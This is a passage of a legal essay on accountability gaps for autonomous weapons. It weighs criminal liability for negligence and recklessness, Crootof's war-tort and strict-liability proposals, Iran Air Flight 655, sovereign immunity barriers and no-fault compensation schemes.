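Her point about control is strong for a crew at a console with seconds to decide, but weaker for the commander who sends out the naval weapon and decides where it patrols, for how long and whether it must stay in radio contact. Like the head of a ministry, that commander can have control without supervising every act. The Patriot crews' confusion is little evidence about whether commanders control these earlier decisions. If the concept of recklessness is unclear, courts and lawmakers can clarify it. According to Crootof,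 Ohlin has also suggested a graduated scale of offenses, which would reduce the unfairness of treating a reckless commander and one who meant to kill as equally guilty.

Still, Ohlin's proposal cannot solve the hard case, because it requires recklessness. It might help convict the commander who ignored the ferry incident, but the accountability gap would remain even if Dickinson accepted everything Ohlin says about control.

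### Making negligence a crime

Other proposals would lower the standard of fault. Corn (2016), in *Autonomous weapons systems*, treats the removal of humans from the loop as inevitable. Crootof describes an earlier draft in which Corn proposed "procurement responsibility". Under it, the military or civilian officials who acquire a weapon would be criminally responsible for failures that were objectively foreseeable when they reviewed it and checked that it could comply with the law. In the cruise ship case, an official who approved the weapon without having it tested against liners might be liable. An advantage of the proposal is that it focuses on someone who had months to decide.

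Crootof argues that this proposal, like the attempts to stretch command responsibility, amounts to criminalizing negligence. There are precedents. In 1921 a German court in Leipzig convicted a captain of causing death through culpable negligence for passing on what he wrongly believed was an order to kill wounded enemy soldiers. Azerbaijan and the Netherlands allow prosecutions for war crimes committed negligently.

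She objects, first, that criminal law prohibits conduct, while tort law requires payment for the harm it causes. Negligence standards weigh the burden of a precaution against the harm it would avoid. This makes sense for a useful but dangerous activity, but the law should not treat any number of war crimes as optimal. The distinction is less firm than it sounds because, as Crootof acknowledges, many states already punish negligent killing.

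Her practical objection is better. Lethal accidents are common in war, and the rule of proportionality allows some unintended civilian deaths. If negligence were enough for criminal liability, she argues, every commander would be a war criminal. Prosecutions would look political or would never happen, and international criminal law would lose its authority. Lawmakers also could not easily confine the rule to autonomous weapons, because it is hard to explain why careless use of a robotic torpedo should be a crime when equally careless use of an ordinary one is not.

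This argument works against ordinary negligence. It is less persuasive against gross negligence, where someone knows of a risk but trusts their own precautions to avert it. If Crootof is right that tribunals already apply a similar standard in command responsibility cases, that standard has not made all commanders criminally liable.

According to the sources Crootof cites, American military law already allows a conviction when someone with a duty of care causes a death by failing to take the care a reasonable person would have taken. The officer who never opened the report on the naval weapon's trials might therefore be charged at a court-martial, though not with a war crime. Such a charge seems unlikely, since nobody faced one even for the careless errors at Kunduz. One case cannot prove much, but it fits Crootof's prediction that prosecutors would not use such a law.

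Finally, Crootof says it is unjust to punish anyone for the independent and unpredictable actions of a weapon. She builds on the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who concluded that nobody should develop or use such systems because nobody can fairly be held liable for them. Crootof rejects his conclusion but agrees that such liability would be unfair, as in her discussion of Henry Wirz. A negligence rule, however, would convict the officer who ignored the trial report but not one who took every care, and the argument from injustice is a weak defense for someone who was careless.

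### Whether the gap is inevitable

In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Kevin Jon Heller challenges objections to autonomous weapons that rest on their not being human. Marta Bo, a researcher in international law, summarizes and disputes his argument about accountability in a 2025 reply, *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*.

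Heller argues that human warfare has the same gap. A soldier who attacks a vehicle, honestly believing it is an enemy tank, commits no war crime, and neither does a soldier whose normally reliable missile malfunctions and kills civilians. By the same reasoning, a submarine captain who honestly mistook the cruise ship for a warship might go free. For Heller, the gap counts against autonomous weapons only if they make it larger, and Heller expects them to misidentify fewer targets than people do.

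Bo doubts that anyone can make this comparison. Statistics on human targeting errors are lacking, and human and machine errors are increasingly hard to separate because people choose and label the data, and the software then influences what other people decide to attack. Bo accepts that the gap already exists but denies that it is inevitable. The law of war crimes mainly targets intended harm, states lack the political will to pursue unintended harm, and officials assume that a certain number of mistakes will happen, but all of this could change.

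Bo expects criminal law to move toward punishing omissions, such as a failure to supervise, and to focus more on whether a person could foresee and understand the risk. Bo also warns against blaming the wrong people, as happened in some aviation accidents where the pilot was blamed even though automated systems had taken over much of the flying. A court could make the same mistake with a watch officer who had three seconds to press an abort button.

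Bo argues persuasively that lawmakers and courts could narrow the gap, though they may not be able to close it. If liability depends on foreseeable risk, an officer who could not have foreseen the sinking would still be innocent, which Crootof considers the right result.

### Digital subordinates and accomplices

In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) write about decision-support systems, which recommend targets for humans to approve. Their main examples are Lavender and Gospel, which Israel used in Gaza. According to the press reports they cite, Lavender initially flagged as many as 37,000 men as potential militants and was wrong up to ten percent of the time, and analysts often spent only about 20 seconds on each target.

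They reject strict liability because serious international crimes have traditionally required moral fault. They also criticize a proposal by Paul Williams and Ryan Westlake that relies on an extended form of "joint criminal enterprise". Under this theory, someone who joins a criminal plan is also liable for further crimes that were a foreseeable consequence of it. The International Criminal Court has never applied the theory, and the tribunal for Cambodia refused to.

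Scharf and Bazzy's alternative is for judges to adapt existing doctrines. Courts would treat the software as a "digital subordinate", which its superiors must test, correct and monitor much as they would train and supervise a soldier. Programmers, procurement officers and operators could count as commanders of the parts they control. Courts could also treat the software as a "digital co-perpetrator" and hold people liable as accessories if they knowingly contributed to its work. For this, Scharf and Bazzy rely on the Katanga case, in which the International Criminal Court convicted Katanga in 2014 as an accessory to an attack on the village of Bogoro. He had not carried out the crimes himself but had provided weapons and support, knowing what was likely to happen.

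The analogy is seriously flawed because Katanga helped human beings who committed crimes, and the rule the court applied concerns a group "acting with a common purpose". Software has no purpose of its own. Calling it a co-perpetrator or a subordinate does not provide the criminal or the crime that these forms of liability require.

Their standard of fault is also somewhat inconsistent. They criticize extended joint criminal enterprise for resting on mere foreseeability, which they equate with negligence, but they would extend accessory liability to people who "should have known" what they were enabling. This would revive the dispute over negligence. Their reading of Katanga as a flexible precedent is also hard to reconcile with Zamani's view that the court refused to base liability on accepting a risk. At most, the case supports convicting people who knew they were helping to commit crimes.

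The proposal is more useful for the systems that Scharf and Bazzy discuss than for the naval weapon. If a commander knows that one recommendation in ten is wrong and still lets analysts approve each one in 20 seconds, a prosecutor could argue ordinary recklessness without treating the software as an accomplice. No human approves individual targets for the naval weapon, so a prosecutor would have no hasty approval to examine.

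Zamani surveys several other ideas. Paola Gaeta would treat the weapon as an "unwitting intermediary" through which a human commits the crime, if that person had enough control and foresaw the likely outcome. This again leaves out the hard case, in which the person lacked that control or foresight. Gabriel Hallevy suggests that some systems could bear criminal liability themselves, as corporations can, but a conviction would then leave nobody to imprison. Jonathan Kwik recommends rigorous technical training for commanders. This might help prosecutors more than a new doctrine would, because a trained commander cannot so easily claim ignorance of the weapon's limits.

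### From an inquiry to a trial

No court has tested these theories in a case about an autonomous weapon. Bo wrote in 2025 that no one had yet been prosecuted for war crimes committed with autonomous weapons or other AI-enabled targeting systems. Scharf and Bazzy cite no such prosecution in their 2026 article and base their argument on cases about human fighters.

Dickinson calls criminal law "an imperfect framework" for these incidents, but says that prosecution may be more appropriate than administrative accountability in some cases and may supplement it in others. She writes that administrative accountability could be "the first step toward criminal responsibility" when an investigation leads to a court-martial. She reports the disagreement over negligence without taking a side.

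This may be more important than she suggests, because outsiders usually cannot tell whether a case is hard. Suppose investigators find a message in which the commander of the naval weapon admits that the weapon confuses liners with troopships. The message is evidence that the sinking was reckless rather than accidental, and a prosecutor may have a case. If the navy never searches the commander's messages, the sinking will still look like an accident.

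Zamani discusses an "advance control directive", in which a commander would set out the legal and operational intent behind using an autonomous weapon before deploying it. Zamani cautions that the weapon might misinterpret or override the directive. Even so, after the sinking an investigator could compare the directive with the trial report and ask why the commander had sent the weapon into a shipping lane.

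## War torts and the responsibility of states

If the inquiry into the cruise ship finds that everyone took reasonable care, prosecutors will have nobody to charge and the passengers' families will have received nothing. Crootof would require the state that launched the weapon to compensate them. She defines a war tort in her 2016 article as a serious violation of international humanitarian law that makes the state responsible, whether or not anyone is guilty of a crime. The same sinking can be both a war crime and a war tort, just as a punch can lead to both a prosecution and a lawsuit.

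### Fault without guilt

Crootof complains that people now call every wartime outrage a "war crime", which implies that a serious violation requires a guilty person. She wants a separate name, borrowed from tort law, for violations that may involve no guilt. She would make the state pay for these whether or not anyone was careless.

She prefers to hold the state liable, instead of an officer or programmer, because the state chooses the weapon, decides how to use it, and can afford to pay, which individual offenders often cannot. In *The Case for War Torts*, Crootof (2022) describes the Al Mahdi case, in which the International Criminal Court ordered reparations but the convicted man had no money, so a trust fund had to pay. A state already answers for its armed forces, so it would be responsible whether lawyers compared the naval weapon to a torpedo or to a sailor. The state could not bring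 back the passengers, but it could pay compensation and give what lawyers call satisfaction, such as a formal apology.

The closest real case is Iran Air Flight 655. On July 3, 1988, the Aegis combat system on the American warship *Vincennes*, in a semi-autonomous mode, labeled the airliner an F-14 fighter. The crew had data suggesting the plane was no threat but authorized a missile launch anyway, and all 290 people aboard died. Iran sued at the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million, or about $213,000 for each person killed. It never admitted fault, and the Navy never publicly punished anyone.

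Crootof infers that states object to moral blame more than to paying. The United States offered the families compensation soon after the attack, while Iran was accusing it of a massacre. The United States also paid about $32 million to civilian victims in Afghanistan and Iraq between 2001 and early 2007, without accepting that it had to. These examples support only half of her argument, because a rich state may pay willingly when it can choose whom to pay and how much, yet still refuse to accept a binding duty to pay.

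### Strict liability

Crootof wants strict liability for autonomous weapons, which means that whoever causes harm must pay for it even if they took reasonable care. Under a negligence rule, victims would bear the cost of such accidents. She thinks negligence may be a better standard for other weapons.

One reason is that negligence is hard to prove. The families would have to find a careless act somewhere in years of programming, testing and command, and then prove that it led to the sinking. Under strict liability they could skip this step.

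Crootof also relies on an argument from the economics of accidents. Some activities are dangerous even when people do them carefully. A negligence rule encourages care but gives people no reason to do these activities less often. Suppose that each patrol by the naval weapon is worth $5 million to the navy but, even with every precaution, has a one-in-a-hundred chance of sinking a liner and causing $1 billion in losses. The expected harm is $10 million per patrol. A careful navy owes nothing under a negligence rule, so it keeps patrolling. If it were strictly liable, it would pay an average of $10 million per patrol and would do better to leave the weapon in port.

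Strict liability would also encourage states to protect their weapons against hackers. Crootof would allow a state a defense if it proved that the victim had knowingly taken an unreasonable risk. A captain who ignored a warning about the patrol zone might lose a claim on this ground, but passengers asleep in their cabins would not.

### A tribunal for war torts

Crootof suggests a broad treaty on autonomous weapons, to which states could add a protocol on liability. The protocol could require them to pass laws on war torts and perhaps to waive their immunity from suit. More ambitiously, states could create a special tribunal, which they might accept more readily than the International Court of Justice because it would hear only one kind of claim. Independent lawyers, whom she calls "International Representative Plaintiffs", would choose which cases to bring on behalf of victims, much as prosecutors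 choose which crimes to charge. A single country could also let its own courts hear war tort claims from anywhere in the world, but Crootof expects this to cause diplomatic trouble.

States have no obvious reason to agree to any of this. Crootof admits that decades of effort have produced very little comparable liability for cross-border pollution. She thinks autonomous weapons are different because, without a tort regime, public anger after the first disaster would push courts to stretch criminal law. States should therefore prefer the tort regime. Flight 655 is evidence against this prediction, since the outcry over 290 dead civilians led to a settlement but no public punishment.

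### Whether an accident breaks the law

Dickinson objects that tort law may not be available for many of these harms because nobody will have been negligent. This does not defeat Crootof's proposal, because strict liability does not require negligence, and Dickinson notes that tort law sometimes allows it. But even under strict liability, a war tort as Crootof defined it in 2016 requires a serious violation of international humanitarian law, and an accident that nobody could reasonably have prevented may not be one.

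The best evidence for this comes from Crootof's own later writing. In 2022 she explained that the law excuses a mistake if it was both honest and reasonable, and that war produces many such mistakes. The legal review of a new weapon does not hold it to an objective safety standard. Attackers must take feasible precautions, but this requirement is easy to meet. The US military's *Law of War Manual* says that mistakes and accidents that kill civilians do not in themselves breach this duty. Crootof concludes that, however many people die, many accidents involve neither state responsibility nor criminal law.

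Her 2016 proposal works well in the case of the officer who never opened the report on the weapon's sea trials. Releasing the weapon without reading the report was arguably a failure to take feasible precautions, so the state may have violated the law. If everyone had read all the relevant reports and the weapon still misidentified the liner as a warship, the state could argue that its forces had acted reasonably and broken no rule. The families' lawyers might reply that only someone with a mistaken belief can make a reasonable mistake, and that the weapon had no beliefs. It is hard to predict which side would win. Under strict liability, the families would not have to prove carelessness as part of their claim, but they might still have to prove it to establish the violation.

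### The wider proposal of 2022

In a second law review article, also called *War Torts*, Crootof drops the requirement of a violation. States would pay for harm to civilians from both lawful and unlawful acts in armed conflict, whatever weapon they used. People who lived beside an arms depot that an enemy lawfully bombed would have a claim, which they lack today. The sinking of the cruise ship would be covered even if it was a reasonable mistake.

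Abraham reports in *Frameworks for Accountability* that this article leaves open whether liability should be strict or depend on reasonable care. The choice matters for autonomous weapons because, if states had to pay only for carelessness, the families in Crootof's hard case would again receive no compensation.

Abraham mainly criticizes the wider proposal for covering too much. Crootof compares war to lawful but risky activities, such as keeping a dog or building a reservoir, where the owner may have to pay for any damage. Abraham replies that in peacetime nobody may injure other people without consent or authority, whereas injuring people is part of the purpose of war. Requiring reparations for lawful civilian deaths would therefore treat the same loss as both permitted and wrongful.

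This is not a contradiction, because payment does not always imply a wrong. Governments pay landowners, for example, when they lawfully take land for a road. Abraham accepts that Crootof could ease the problem with one system for fault-based claims and a separate administrative one for no-fault claims.

### What the label adds

Dickinson also finds it unclear what the idea of war torts adds, since states are already responsible for their violations. Crootof's point about language partly answers this. If people hear only about war crimes, they may forget that a state can owe reparation even when no individual is guilty. The term "war torts" can remind them of that duty, but it does not make the state pay.

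Crootof also argues that the category would show which violations are serious enough to require reparation. But under the existing rules she cites, a state owes full reparation for the injury caused by any internationally wrongful act, regardless of how serious the act is. Her category could therefore backfire if states used it to avoid making reparation for lesser violations.

The new elements in the 2016 article are the tribunal and the independent plaintiffs, which Dickinson does not address in her criticism. The 2022 version is a better answer to her objection because it would require states to pay compensation even when an attack is lawful, which international law does not currently require.

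Crootof also wants the money to reach individuals. At present, one state claims reparations from another and may spend them on general rebuilding. States also often give up their citizens' claims in peace treaties. Abraham notes that Crootof does not settle whether individuals or their governments should have the right to claim. Abraham would leave that right with governments. A government that wanted good relations with the naval power could then abandon the cruise passengers' claim.

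### Courts and immunity

Dickinson's most damaging objection is that few courts could hear these cases. Only states can sue at the International Court of Justice, they are often reluctant to, and both sides must consent to the court's jurisdiction. According to Crootof, only 72 of the 193 UN members accepted its compulsory jurisdiction in 2016, and China, France, Russia and the United States were not among them. When the court does have jurisdiction, it can award large sums. In 2022 it ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million for wartime injuries to people, property and the environment. Abraham reports that several judges criticized the award's lack of clarity, and one described the amounts as "snatched from thin air".

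Victims who turn to domestic courts face other barriers. In *Mind the Gap*, Human Rights Watch explains that nobody can sue the US government unless it has waived its immunity. The Federal Tort Claims Act waives it for many claims, but three exceptions protect the military:

- **Discretionary functions.** This exception covers policy choices, which could include selecting a weapon or deciding to use it in a particular place.
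- **Combatant activities.** Claims arising from wartime combat are barred, even if nobody has formally declared war.
- **Foreign countries.** Claims that arise abroad are barred, even if officials planned the operation in the United States.

When heirs of the Flight 655 passengers sued the United States, the combat exception barred their claim. The manufacturer of the air-defense system avoided liability on similar grounds. If the cruise ship sank on the high seas, the foreign country exception might not apply, but the combat exception probably would.

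American contractors have a further defense if the government approved precise specifications, the weapon met them, and the contractor did not hide known dangers. Software also makes it harder to prove a defect. The naval weapon's fault would probably be in its software, and courts do not appear to have applied the rules on manufacturing defects to software, because nothing tangible is manufactured. A court can infer a defect when a car's brakes fail, since sound brakes do not normally fail, but it cannot infer one so easily from civilian deaths, because some of them are lawful.

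The families could instead challenge the weapon's design, but they might find no comparable weapon with a safer design. A court might also decide that the navy, which had ordered a custom-built system, was a more suitable defendant than the company that built it, even though the navy would be immune from suit.

This evidence is mostly American and dates from 2015, but victims elsewhere have similar problems. Britain's Supreme Court let the families of soldiers killed in Iraq sue their government, but said the government would remain immune for high-level policy and decisions made in the heat of battle. Foreign victims usually cannot sue the attacking state in their own courts either, because foreign states are immune there. *Tort Liability in Warfare* (2024) argues that legal doctrine does not require this near-blanket immunity and that the policy reasons behind it are inadequate. If so,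 legislatures could remove it, as Crootof's protocol might require, but they would be making their own states liable to pay.

Crootof's *Implementing War Torts* (2023) compares other possible institutions, including claims commissions and victims' funds. She saw Russia's invasion of Ukraine as an opportunity to create a permanent body, because the UN General Assembly had recommended a register of damage and Ukraine was exploring a claims commission. The Council of Europe has since set up a register, but only for that war. Dickinson's alternative, an inquiry by the navy itself, at least needs no new treaty.

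### No-fault compensation and deterrence

Human Rights Watch considered a simpler scheme in 2015. Families would file a claim with the government that had used the weapon and would have to prove only that it had harmed them. The organization rejected this scheme partly because few governments would agree to it. Countries use such schemes for risky products with a clear social value, such as vaccines, and Human Rights Watch doubts that autonomous weapons have one. It also objects that compensation condemns nobody, and argues that the scheme would do little to deter anyone or to recognize that the victim has been wronged.

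The doubt about governments is reasonable, though it also applies to a ban. The argument about social value is a reason not to field the weapons, but it is a poor reason to deny compensation to people injured by one that a navy has already fielded.

Human Rights Watch is too quick to dismiss the scheme as a deterrent. In the example of the $5 million patrols, paying $10 million has the same effect on the navy's budget whether the money is damages or no-fault compensation. The incentive would be weaker if the scheme capped payments or drew them from a general fund. Human Rights Watch's objection therefore has some merit, because such schemes often limit the defendant's costs.

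Crootof's claim about deterrence is also uncertain, since a state at war may not respond to costs as a business would. The $32 million that the United States paid over several years was tiny compared with the cost of the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. According to Abraham, Crootof doubts in her 2022 article that war torts would directly make states more careful, but suggests they could have an indirect effect. Ronen, in *Avoid or compensate?*, considers a similar rule for incidental injuries and expects it to disrupt the balance of interests in the law of armed conflict.

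A more convincing benefit is the information that claims would provide. In *The Case for War Torts*, Crootof argues that a central system for reporting harm would help militaries learn from their mistakes. If claims showed that the naval weapon had fired at two ferries before it sank the liner, the navy would have difficulty calling the sinking a freak accident.

Crootof sees the lack of condemnation as an advantage, because states may pay more readily if they don't have to admit to a crime. An apology could still give the families some recognition, but Flight 655 suggests that a state may pay without admitting anything.

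In *War Hazards Compensation for Civilians*, Donilon, Hathaway and Squires (2026) propose a broader no-fault scheme, in which states would compensate any civilian harmed by their military operations, whether or not the weapon was autonomous. Their model is an American program from the Second World War era, under which employers or the government must provide workers' compensation when war hazards injure or kill civilian contractors. This model justifies compensation better than the comparison with vaccines does, because it does not depend on the weapon's social value. If a war hazard killed an American contractor servicing the naval weapon, the existing program would provide compensation, while a passenger's family would have to hope for a voluntary payment.
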